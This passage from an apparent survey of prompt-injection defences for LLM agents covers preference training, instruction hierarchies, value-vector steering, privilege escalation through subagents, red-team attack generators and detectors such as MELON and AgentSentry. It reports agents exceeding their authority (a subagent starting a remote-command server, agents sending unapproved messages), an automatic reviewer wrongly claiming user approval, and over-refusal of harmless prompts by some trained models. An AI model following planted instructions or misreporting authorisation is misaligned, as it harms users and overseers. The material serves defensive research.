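Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls as $\Delta$ grows, so the model learns to make the correct response more likely relative to the incorrect one.

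According to the summary in *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign originally cut the success rate of even optimised attacks such as GCG to about 0%. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results from applying the recipe to a 70-billion-parameter model. GCG succeeded 53.8% of the time on a benchmark of simple instructions. In AgentDojo, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. No attacks succeeded there, but an agent that can complete so few tasks is also less able to carry out an attacker's instructions.

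The researchers traced part of the problem to the training examples, which always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data. The model therefore learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's input is often the user's own request. When a user asked a model trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead. It also changes the source of the training responses. SecAlign took them from an old dataset written by another model, so training also shifted the new model towards that model's style. Meta-SecAlign uses the model's own responses from before training, one to the clean input and one to the planted instruction alone. Omitting either change left the agent completing only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks.

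With both, it completed 84.5%, and the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. It outperformed the undefended model partly because training incidentally stopped it from getting stuck in loops, which the researchers did not see in other models. On three further models, the defence reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by one to two percentage points.

Meta-SecAlign also made the 70-billion-parameter model better at handling instructions as text. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. A refund agent needs this skill to summarise a ticket full of demands. But GCG attacks still succeeded 47.1% of the time, only a modest improvement on SecAlign.

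The researchers also warn that their method depends on the application clearly marking which text is trusted, and that it can't protect an agent that must decide for itself which part of its input to follow. The refund agent must partly do this, because the same ticket may contain a request it should grant and one it should ignore.

### Marking rank in the embeddings

Markers show only where a message begins and ends. A developer can instead attach the rank to every token, by changing the starting vector, or embedding, that the model assigns to it. In instructional segment embeddings (ISE), the model learns one extra vector for each rank and adds it to the embedding of every token at that rank:

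$$E_f[x_t] = E_{\mathrm{tok}}[x_t] + E_{\mathrm{seg}}[h_t].$$

Here $E_{\mathrm{tok}}[x_t]$ is the ordinary embedding of the token at position $t$, and $E_{\mathrm{seg}}[h_t]$ is the vector for its rank $h_t$. ISE learns these rank vectors and can mark any number of ranks. The rotation in *ASIDE* (Zverev et al.) has a similar effect, but it is fixed in advance and separates only two kinds of text.

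Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, combined ISE with StruQ's reserved tokens and SecAlign's preference pairs to teach models five ranks. From highest to lowest, the ranks are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. Any two ranks can conflict, which gives ten possible pairs.

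Ordinary preference training treats every violation as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger's loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta - \delta)$, instead demands a larger preference for the correct response when the violation is worse. Number the ranks from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom. If an instruction at rank $j$ conflicts with one at the higher rank $i$, their best-performing version sets

$$\delta(i,j) = 0.3 \times (j - i) \times (4 - i).$$

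The offset grows with the distance between the two ranks and with the importance of the instruction under attack. It is 4.8 when tool output conflicts with the platform's rules, but only 0.3 when it conflicts with the user's message. For the refund agent, a planted instruction that contradicts the developer's policy would have an offset of 2.7. This training therefore helps a company more if it writes its limits into the policy than if the harness includes them in each request.

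The table compares versions of one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column gives the share of conflicts that each version resolved in favour of the higher rank, averaged over the ten pairs. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that it refused.

| Training | Conflicts resolved | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, with markers added | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| Preference pairs, equal weight | 81.4% | 12.0% |
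| Offset based on distance only | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Offset based on distance only, without ISE | 67.7% | 57.6% |
| Offset based on distance and importance | 83.8% | 5.7% |

ISE did little to help the model resolve conflicts, but without it the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Bolliger and Jäger think that without ISE the model could detect the markers around a passage but could not link the passage to a rank, so it refused by default.

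The first row makes the training look more effective than it was. The untrained model had never seen the new markers and gave an empty reply to about half of the conflicts. When Bolliger and Jäger presented the same conflicts as plain text, it resolved 66.0% of them, and the best trained version resolved 79.3%. The gain over equal weights is also small, at 2.4 percentage points with only one training run for each, so the lower refusal rate is a stronger argument for the new loss.

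Even the best version resolved only 71.9% of conflicts between neighbouring ranks, compared with 97.5% between the top and bottom ranks. Bolliger and Jäger did not test agents that take real actions, so their results don't show whether it would also stop a tool call.

### Editing the cached values

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) enforce the ranking without training. Their method, V-Steer, edits value vectors, the numbers that each attention head (a unit that mixes information between positions) computes for every token in the prompt. The model stores these vectors and reuses them for every token it writes, so a single edit affects the whole response.

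The output of head $h$ is a weighted sum of the value vectors $v_{h,t}$, with attention weights $\alpha_{h,t}$. V-Steer multiplies each vector by a factor $m_t$:

$$o_h = \sum_t \alpha_{h,t}\,(m_t\, v_{h,t}).$$

By default, $m_t$ is 3.5 for tokens in the higher-ranking instruction, 0.25 for tokens in the conflicting lower-ranking one and 1 for everything else. V-Steer calculates how much each instruction contributes, through each head, to the first token of the response, and edits only the heads in which the lower-ranking instruction contributes more. Editing all heads made the models follow the system instruction slightly more often, but produced 14 times as many responses that broke down into repetition.

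V-Steer raised the rate at which three open models followed the system message from between 4% and 18% to between 70% and 92% on Control Illusion, a benchmark of direct conflicts, such as a system message that requires English and a user who requires French. On IHEval, a broader benchmark, V-Steer combined with a prompt stating the hierarchy slightly outperformed a recent training method on three of four models. V-Steer added about 1% to the time per token.

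The standard version works only if someone specifies which words conflict, as the researchers could in these tests. A simpler version boosts the entire system message and suppresses the entire user message. At the default strength, it lowered one model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%. A weaker setting reduced the loss to 1.9 percentage points, and the model then followed the system message in 60.6% of conflicts, up from 6.8%.

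A company can use V-Steer only if it can edit the model's internal values, which rules out most commercial models accessed over the internet. The refund agent also can't know in advance which sentence of a ticket an attacker wrote. If it suppressed the whole ticket, it would weaken the planted instruction, but also the invoice number and amount it needs to issue a correct refund.

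## Where a trained hierarchy fails

Without V-Steer, the three open models tested on Geng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, Control Illusion, seldom followed the system message, even though no one was attacking them. Training has since helped, but a trained hierarchy still fails in several ways, some of which have little to do with the attacker's skill.

### Plain conflicts in long conversations

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can look for the point where a wrong answer began. Kariyappa and Suh did this in June 2026. Besides the instruction part of a message, $\psi_I(m, C)$, they define a data part, $\psi_D(m, C)$, which is content that the model uses without acting on it. In ticket 4417, the statement that the customer paid twice is data, and the implied request for a refund is an instruction. If $I(C)$ is the set of all the instruction parts,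 the model should follow

$$A(C) = \{\, i \in I(C) : \text{no higher-ranking } j \in I(C) \text{ conflicts with } i \,\}.$$

A model can fail at three stages. It can miss or misread an instruction that belongs in $A(C)$, which Kariyappa and Suh call an identification failure. It can find the relevant instructions but rank them wrongly, which is a resolution failure. Or it can work out the right set and then write a response that violates it, which is a realisation failure.

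To find which stage fails, the researchers took existing tests in which a system message conflicts with a later user message, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. They ran Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts about format and wording, and on 1,860 about guarding secrets or access. A program graded each response. For each failure, a language model then read the reasoning to identify the first stage that went wrong.

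Failures generally increased with distance, but the models failed in different ways. On format conflicts with nothing inserted, Qwen3.6 mostly failed to rank the instructions correctly. As the gap grew, it increasingly missed the relevant instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to guard a secret, it had usually reasoned correctly before giving the wrong response. In one realisation failure, the system message told the model to keep an access code out of its response, and a user asked for the system message rewritten as pseudocode. The model noted the rule in its reasoning but included the access code in the pseudocode.

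In a separate test, Gemma 4 had to keep answering in English when a user asked for French. It did so 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. But when the researchers asked it only whether the latest message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was right almost every time. This suggests that a separate check for conflicts could help repair the failure.

Kariyappa and Suh therefore used the model to monitor itself. In one version, a parallel run of the model checks the input for conflicts while the main run starts its response. If the check finds a conflict, the harness discards the response, adds a warning and starts again. In the other, the model drafts a response, reviews it against the higher-ranking instructions and revises it if necessary. The draft review cut failures on format conflicts by 81% to 99% across Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On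 Gemma 4, it raised the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input check.

The monitors did less well against an attacker that could revise its message up to eight times. The input check cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%, and the draft review cut them by 30%. The input check had flagged nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, so in those cases the model broke the rule despite a warning. A harness could instead refuse to execute any write once the check flags a message, but the amount of legitimate work this would block depends on the model. The input check raised warnings on 12.2% of harmless format requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.2% with Gemma 4.

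### More sources than levels

These tests set one system instruction against one user instruction. The refund agent reads text from finance staff, support staff, account owners, resellers and strangers, and almost all of it arrives as tool output. A role-based hierarchy ranks all tool output equally, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer a finance record to a reseller's email.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the harness attach a privilege number to each instruction. A rule at the start of the prompt explains how to compare the numbers. In one format, the lower number takes priority, so 1 overrides 5. In the other, the higher number takes priority, so 82 overrides 61, and a developer can add a level between any two existing ones. A company could give its finance records a high privilege and a stranger's email a low one without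 retraining the model.

The researchers built a benchmark of 853 tasks to test whether models can use such numbers. In the 427 coding tasks, the model solves a short programming problem while following 12 style instructions, each with its own privilege. Some of the instructions conflict, as when one requires two-space indentation and another requires tabs. The other 426 tasks take prompts from 46 real agents and add conflicts with up to seven privilege levels. The researchers assigned the privileges at random and did not disguise any instructions or try to trick the model.

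The best models passed fewer than half of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. A pass requires following every winning instruction, so models follow a single winning instruction more often than they pass a task. The coding tasks had six winning instructions on average. If a model followed each one independently with probability $p$, it would follow all six with probability $p^6$, so a 40% pass rate would mean that $p$ is about 86%. An error rate of about one in seven may be tolerable for code style, but an agent with that error rate should not decide whose instructions can change bank details.

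Some of these mistakes are ordinary lapses in following a long list of rules, but scores also fell when the researchers added levels and kept the rest of the task the same. Changing only the format of the privilege numbers lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, and even different numbers in the same order could change a model's behaviour. A model that had learned the rule would treat 82 against 61 the same as 70 against 61. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are now several releases old, and newer models may do better.

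Zhang and colleagues leave the harness to assign the privileges. They also write the privilege numbers as ordinary text, so an attacker could imitate them in a ticket unless the harness removes the imitations, as StruQ does for its reserved tokens. A model can be trained on more levels, but Bolliger and Jäger's five-rank model often failed on conflicts between neighbouring ranks, and adding levels makes those conflicts more common.

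### Untrusted text in a trusted role

A model that ranks its instructions perfectly will still obey an attacker if the harness gives the attacker's text a high rank. *When Context Gets Root* (He et al.) calls this instruction privilege escalation. It differs from an attack with forged markers, in which the attacker tries to mislead the model about a text's role, because here the harness really did assign the role.

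Outside text can gain authority whenever a harness builds a new context out of an old one. When an agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the harness typically presents the assignment as a user message. If the first agent copied the assignment from a web page or a ticket, an outsider's words now have a user's authority. Long-running goals and scheduled tasks can have the same effect. Some harnesses also let an agent write the standing instructions for a new specialised agent, and outside text that enters those instructions gains the authority of a system message.

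Suppose text in a ticket causes the refund agent to schedule a reminder for 1 July about a reseller's new bank details. On that day, the harness starts a new session and presents the reminder as the user's request. The new session doesn't include the ticket, so the model has no sign that the request came from outside.

He and colleagues demonstrated the effect on GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They used a code repository containing instructions to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The server's code made this purpose obvious. The main agent inspected the server and declined to start it when it read the request directly. But when it passed the request to a second agent, that agent received it as a user message and started the server.

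They then switched on automatic permission review, in which another model examines each risky action and decides whether the user authorised it. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but approved it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved it. The reviewer had judged authorisation from the same mislabelled record that misled the first layer of defence, and a second layer adds little if it relies on the same labels.

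He and colleagues tried 13 attack goals on six coding-agent harnesses, including stealing data, altering files and running code remotely. They achieved all 13 on every harness when the agent could act without review, and all 13 under automatic review on the three harnesses that offered it. Once outside text had gained a user's role, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average, excluding attempts in which the first agent never passed the text on. Attacks aimed at the system role succeeded in 80.3% of all attempts. The study did not cover business software, but a service desk in which agents pass jobs to one another has the same weakness.

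Hierarchy training makes a wrong label more harmful, because the model relies on the label more. The error is in ordinary software, though, where a developer can correct it. Let $P(c)$ be the rank of a piece of text $c$ when it first reaches the agent, and $P_{\mathrm{har}}(c)$ the rank that the harness gives it in a later context. Escalation occurs when $P_{\mathrm{har}}(c) > P(c)$, so a harness could prevent it by recording where each text came from and never raising its rank. But the assignment that one agent writes for another usually mixes the user's wishes with facts and phrases from what the first agent has read. If the harness gives the whole assignment the rank of its least trusted source, the second agent has no instructions it may follow. The harness would have to pass on the user's original request separately and attach everything else as data.

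### Many copies of the same attack

Developers respond to new attacks partly by training models on them, but more data may not help if most of it repeats a few tricks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by a team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. The team ran two published tools, each of which trains a model to write injections, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

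| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in which an attack worked | 33.39% | 68.75% |
| Working attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Highest success rate of a new attack after retraining | 27.5% | 47.5% |

In three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, the tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. They attribute this at least partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, tends to reuse it everywhere. Both tools had a check to encourage variety, but it measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

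The last row of the table compares 11 successful attacks with 19, out of 40 tasks that the researchers chose because simple attacks had already worked on them. The gap of eight tasks could be partly luck. The two collections also came from different tools, so they differ in more than size. Both models in the comparison were retrained, so it does not show that the larger collection left Qwen3-4B worse off than no training.

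An earlier paper from the same three institutions, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does compare a model before and after such training. The researchers added RL-Hammer's attacks to a set of fixed ones and trained Qwen3-4B on both. The generated attacks clustered around two templates. Afterwards, the average success rate of the fixed attacks left out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of them rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The lower average is little reassurance to a company whose attacker can keep trying until he finds the kind of attack that now works more often. The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 61.9% to 49.5%.

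Larger developers have had the same problem. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, which helps explain why OpenAI used a varied group of defenders. It also reports that Anthropic trained early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, and that these versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted. A company that pastes tickets into user messages could run into that weakness.

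He, Wang and colleagues propose to fix this by rewarding the attacking model for using new techniques. A language model describes the strategy behind each successful attack, and the attacking model gets a higher reward for attacks that the recorded strategies explain poorly. Without this reward, the success rate of an unseen attack against the retrained defender rose from 20% to 25% during training. With it, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. Because the run with the reward started at a much higher rate, the difference between the final rates, 20% and 25%, is a better guide to the reward's value than the size of the fall.

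The Waterloo-led researchers' newer system, PIPETTE, uses a similar reward. Zorz reports that attackers who kept rewriting their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original.

### How much authority a ticket has

Both of these systems also train the agent to check each action against the user's task. In the version by He, Wang and colleagues, the agent must be able to derive its next tool calls from the user's request alone, without relying on directions in what it has read. This works when a user asks for a summary of a web page. But the refund agent's user message is "Handle ticket 4417", which isn't enough to derive a refund from. The agent has to read the ticket to learn what to do, so the user's request gives the customer's text some authority, and the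 ranking does not specify how much.

Suppose the ticket makes five requests.

| Request in the ticket | What decides whether the agent should act |
|---|---|
| Refund my second March payment | The policy allows it if billing records show two payments |
| Cancel my subscription | Whether the sender owns the subscription |
| Send a copy of the confirmation to my accountant | The policy does not mention copies |
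| Refund February too, as your colleague promised | Whether the company has a record of the promise |
| Replace a reseller's bank details | Nothing in the policy lets a customer ask for this |

The same person wrote all five instructions in one message with one role, so a rule that ranks instructions by source has to treat them alike. Both choices are wrong, because the customer doesn't get her refund if the agent ignores the ticket, and a reseller loses his commissions if the agent obeys it.

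A defender of the hierarchy can reply that the ticket needs no rank of its own. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a higher-ranking instruction can delegate authority to tool output, and the refund policy does so. The customer's authority therefore comes from the company and extends only as far as the policy allows. The first request falls within it and the last does not. (The Model Spec's wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a revision in August 2026, and none of the changes they list concerns delegation.)

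The Model Spec also describes how to limit what an agent does with delegated authority. The agent and the user should share a "scope of autonomy", which states what the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in structured fields, such as permitted tools and maximum cost. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell readers to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The user did delegate authority to the page, but the assistant should notice that these steps make no sense for an IT department and ask the user to confirm them.

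This is the best available answer, and it leaves most of the work to whoever writes the policy, which has to cover the accountant's copy as well as the refund. The refund agent also works at night, when it has nobody to ask, so the company needs a queue to hold doubtful requests until morning.

Experiments suggest that agents are less likely to take unapproved actions when their limits are stated explicitly. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) presents 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email requests both an internal action that the user has authorised, such as updating a tracker, and a message to an outside contact, which the user has not approved. Neither request is disguised or supported by false claims. When the user had only described what the agent could do, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% of the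 time and GPT-5.2 65% of the time. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A refund policy that lists only permitted actions may therefore be less safe than one that also states what a ticket can never authorise.

Models also comply with fewer unauthorized requests after handling legitimate ones. In another 300 scenarios, a user let the agent act on certain requests from a particular sender, who then asked for something outside that permission. The three models complied 29.9% to 36.2% of the time when they had seen no earlier requests. After handling some legitimate ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 7.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 still complied about 24% of the time. An agent that starts a fresh context for each ticket doesn't see earlier requests. But including them has risks, because an attacker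 who can add to the history can make unusual requests look normal.

Training against injections does not necessarily teach this kind of judgement. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 70B and a SecAlign-trained version of it thousands of emails that asked for a reply. When the user had asked only for a summary, both models should have sent nothing. On emails that claimed no special authority, the original model replied 49.8% of the time and the SecAlign version 85.1%. The system message allowed actions that the user had authorised or that company policy verifiably supported. This policy may have conflicted with the simpler rule SecAlign training teaches. Both models are old, but the result shows that resisting planted commands and staying within the limits of a user's request are separate skills.

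Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even a model with excellent judgement faces a trade-off. If an honest ticket and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent after every check it can make, it must act on both with the same probability $p$. It then refuses the honest ticket with probability $1 - p$ and obeys the fraudulent one with probability $p$. These error rates add up to 1, so training cannot lower both.

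The agent can still choose the cheaper error. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of such tickets are fraudulent, that obeying a fraudulent one costs the company $L$, and that sending an honest one to a person costs $r$. Acting automatically is cheaper on average if

$$qL < (1-q)\,r.$$

If each ticket takes $10 of staff time, an automatic $40 credit makes sense as long as fewer than one in five of these tickets are fraudulent. For a change of bank details that could divert $30,000, the limit is about one in 3,000. The right decision can therefore differ between the two actions even if the text, its source and its rank are the same.

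The argument applies only where the agent cannot tell the two tickets apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how often that happens. It should rarely happen with claims of a double charge, because the billing system records how many times a customer paid. A request to change bank details is harder to verify, because the company's own records don't show whether a reseller has opened a new account. Somebody has to ask the reseller, using contact details that neither the ticket's author nor the agent could have changed.

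## Detecting injected text and hijacked actions

A company that can't fully trust the model's judgement can add a separate detector to the agent's loop. The detector can check text, such as an incoming ticket, before the model reads it. It can also check a tool call before the harness executes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a coding agent with detectors in both places.

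### Filtering incoming text

The simplest filters match phrases from known attacks, so new wording easily evades them. A trained classifier works better on reworded attacks. It is usually a small language model, such as DeBERTa, trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each passage, and the harness blocks those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. A company can instead use a general-purpose model as the filter. *PromptSleuth* (2025) has a model reason about whether the text introduces a task that differs from the assigned one.

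A business inbox is hard for all of these filters because customers write to make requests. "Please ignore my last email and refund the April invoice instead" is an ordinary ticket worded like an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) explains that a classifier trained only on attacks can learn to treat their vocabulary as a sign of malice. Most classifiers also receive only the passage, so they can't check whether the refund policy allows the sender's request.

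*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how often detectors flag harmless text that resembles an attack. One classifier had an F1 score above 0.98 on text similar to its training data, but it flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) None of the three classifiers that Shire and Kim trained could reach an F1 of 0.95 at any threshold while flagging 10% or fewer of those prompts.

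Training on harmless lookalikes almost eliminated false alarms on similar lookalikes, but many false alarms remained on the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on text from the same public sources would help, so a company might get better results by training on its own tickets. They also chose difficult prompts, so one third is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate for an ordinary inbox. Length can cause false alarms too. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-alarm rates for several earlier detectors on long documents, and support tickets often quote long email threads.

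### False alarms in a large inbox

Suppose the software company receives 10,000 tickets a day, of which five are malicious. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% detection flags about 100 legitimate tickets and catches four or five attacks, so only about one flagged ticket in 23 is malicious. If a person needs five minutes to review each flagged ticket, the reviews take nearly nine hours a day, and about 100 honest customers wait for their refunds. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a detector that flagged nothing would classify 99.95% of the tickets correctly.

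In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) set the detection threshold to allow only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless inputs. Their classifier then caught 65.3% of attacks, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%. Their benchmark did not include tool calls.

Salesforce has tested a detector closer to the refund case. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes A2X Guard, which checks messages that customers' own agents send to a business's agent. It reads the conversation so far and the business's written policies, so staff can change a refund limit by editing the text. The researchers compared it on 5,212 messages with GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model given the same rules. The table applies the published rates to the company's inbox.

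| Detector | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1% | 90% | 100 | 4 or 5 |
| PromptShield | 0.1% | 65% | 10 | 3 |
| A2X Guard | 2.3% | 75% | 230 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna as judge | 33% | 79% | 3,300 | 4 |

Real tickets would give different rates, and Salesforce tested its own product on its own benchmark. But the last row shows why a capable model is not necessarily a usable filter. At the rate in that row, Joseph and colleagues write, "human review queues drown and teams turn safeguards off".

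A false alarm does less harm if the harness doesn't block the flagged text. When Anthropic's filter flags a tool's output, the harness passes it to the agent with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. This protects less than blocking, since GPT-5.3 sometimes broke a rule despite a similar warning in Kariyappa and Suh's tests. Attackers can also tailor their wording to get past a filter, and the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's.

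### MELON: running the step without the user's request

A detector on tool calls can test what caused a call, so it doesn't have to judge how a ticket sounds. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that once planted text has taken over an agent, the next call depends on that text and hardly at all on the user's request. They run each step a second time with the request hidden and compare the results:

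1. The agent proposes its next tool calls, and the harness holds them.
2. The harness gives the same model all the tool outputs so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The harness adds any tool calls from this masked run to a list that it keeps for the whole task.
4. It compares each proposed call $c$ with each listed call $h$, and stops the agent if any pair is too similar.

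To compare two calls, an embedding model turns a short description of each into a vector $\phi$. The harness raises an alarm if

$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > 0.8 .$$

The list is needed because the agent starts the attacker's task immediately in the masked run but may finish the user's task first in the normal run. If the agent ignores the planted text in the normal run, it never proposes a matching call and can continue.

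MELON works well when an employee asks the agent to summarise ticket 4417, since both runs would request a change of bank details only if the planted text had caused it. But the usual request is "Handle ticket 4417". The masked run would then read an honest customer's request and might issue the same credit as the normal run, in which case MELON would block a legitimate refund. In testing, it stopped nine of 97 harmless tasks for the same reason. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that such tasks are real security risks, but they are the refund agent's normal work.

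The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the attacker succeeded through the agent's written reply, which MELON does not check.

The paper's title calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers a version that uses $n$ different masking instructions and averages their scores. If the average similarity for attacks is $\mu_V$ and the alarm threshold is $\theta$, the chance of missing an attack is at most

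$$e^{-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2}, \quad \text{provided } \mu_V > \theta .$$

This bound assumes that the masked runs make independent errors. But the runs all use the same model to read the same text, so one clever wording could mislead most of them. The bound also doesn't apply if an attacker gets the average below the threshold.

### AgentSentry: removing the suspect text and trying again

MELON stops the agent when it finds an attack, so an honest customer whose record contains planted text gets no refund. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, a defence first published in February, try to remove the planted text and let the agent continue. After each tool result, the harness saves the agent's state and makes up to four trial runs in which no tool call takes effect:

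| | Text as received | Text with suspect passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | What does the agent propose? | Does it still propose that? |
| Question about the text | Does the text try to direct the agent, and towards what action? | Does that action still appear? |

The question about the text makes the model quote any passages that try to take control. Ordinary code then deletes those passages and keeps the rest. The main test compares the two runs in the top row. If $a$ is the proposed call, the score is

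$$S = p(a \mid \text{request, original text}) - p(a \mid \text{request, cleaned text}),$$

where $p$ is the share of trial runs that propose $a$. The researchers used one run of each kind, so a score of 1 means that the call disappeared when the suspect passages did. AgentSentry raises an alarm if this happens and the action in the bottom row disappears too. It can also raise one when control shifts gradually over three tool results, or when the agent later proposes an action that an earlier trial exposed.

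After an alarm, the agent chooses its next action from the cleaned text. The harness then checks that the user's request, trusted data or the remaining text supports each sensitive argument. In ticket 4417, AgentSentry should delete the paragraph about the reseller's bank details and keep the complaint about the double charge, so the customer still gets her refund. This depends on the model quoting only the bank paragraph, because she loses the refund if it also quotes her request for one.

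In AgentSentry's main tests, none of 949 attacks succeeded on any of three models, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.39% for each model. AgentSentry did worse in longer tasks designed to test it, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Two of 19 attacks aimed at its mechanism also succeeded. In both, the planted text supplied a false recipient as an ordinary-looking fact, so there was no command for AgentSentry to remove.

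### AgentVisor: a checker that doesn't read the ticket

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, published in April, place a second model between the agent and its tools. This checker sees the system message, the user's request, the proposed call, and a record of earlier calls with short summaries of their results. It does not see the raw text that the agent has read. It makes three checks in order:

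- Suitability: does the system message allow this agent to use this tool?
- Taint: does the call serve the user's request, or does it introduce a new goal?
- Integrity: do the arguments match the people, amounts and limits already established?

If a call fails the check, the checker returns a structured message that names the broken rule, explains the conflict and restates the permitted goal. The agent then proposes a replacement call without seeing the raw outside text, and the harness runs it without a further check. Allowing more corrections raised task success under indirect attack by less than two percentage points and took up to 1.9 times as long.

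The table compares the three defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. Each pair of percentages gives the result without the defence, then with it, averaged over the attacks in that paper.

| | MELON | AgentSentry | AgentVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 16.1% → 0.2% | 26.2% → 0% | 8.8% → 0.4% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 69.1% → 58.8% | 50.4% → 74.1% | 70.4% → 72.7% |
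| User tasks completed without an attack | 80.4% → 68.0% | 78.4% → 76.3% | 85.0% → 85.0% |
| Extra cost | About twice the model calls | 1.8 times the calls without an attack, 2.1 times under attack (measured on Qwen3-Max) | One check per proposed call, plus a retry if it fails; 1.4 times the running time without an attack, 1.7 times under attack |

The papers used different attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences. Zhang and colleagues tested MELON on the same model and found that it raised false alarms on 23.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 2.1% for AgentSentry. However, MELON is a rival to their own method. Even a 2.1% rate would cause about 200 unnecessary interventions a day in the company's inbox.

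The two newer systems complete more tasks largely because they let the agent recover from attacks. A version of AgentSentry that only blocked attacks completed 55.4% of tasks in one set, compared with 92.3% for the full system. Blocking alone also cut AgentVisor's task success under indirect attack from 66.7% to 13.3%. GPT-4o is an old model, and these attacks would probably succeed less often against a current one, so a detector would have fewer to stop while needing about as many extra calls.

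### Detectors that share the agent's weakness

A language model used as a text filter reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can address instructions to it as well as to the agent, and the same wording may work on both. A small classifier only outputs a score, so it can't follow an instruction to approve a ticket, but an attacker can still look for wording that scores low. MELON relies on the agent's susceptibility to injection, because it detects planted instructions only if the agent follows them when the user's request is masked. An instruction that takes effect only when the real request is present could therefore escape detection.

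Defenders mainly protect the checker by keeping the attacker's text away from it. Google's Chrome browser uses a separate model to approve or veto its agent's actions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that this model sees only metadata about each action, so a web page cannot poison it directly. Parker adds that the checker has less context but also a simpler job. Ying and colleagues argue that a separate check is useful even if the checker is no more capable than the agent, because models often recognise an injection when asked about it but still act on it.

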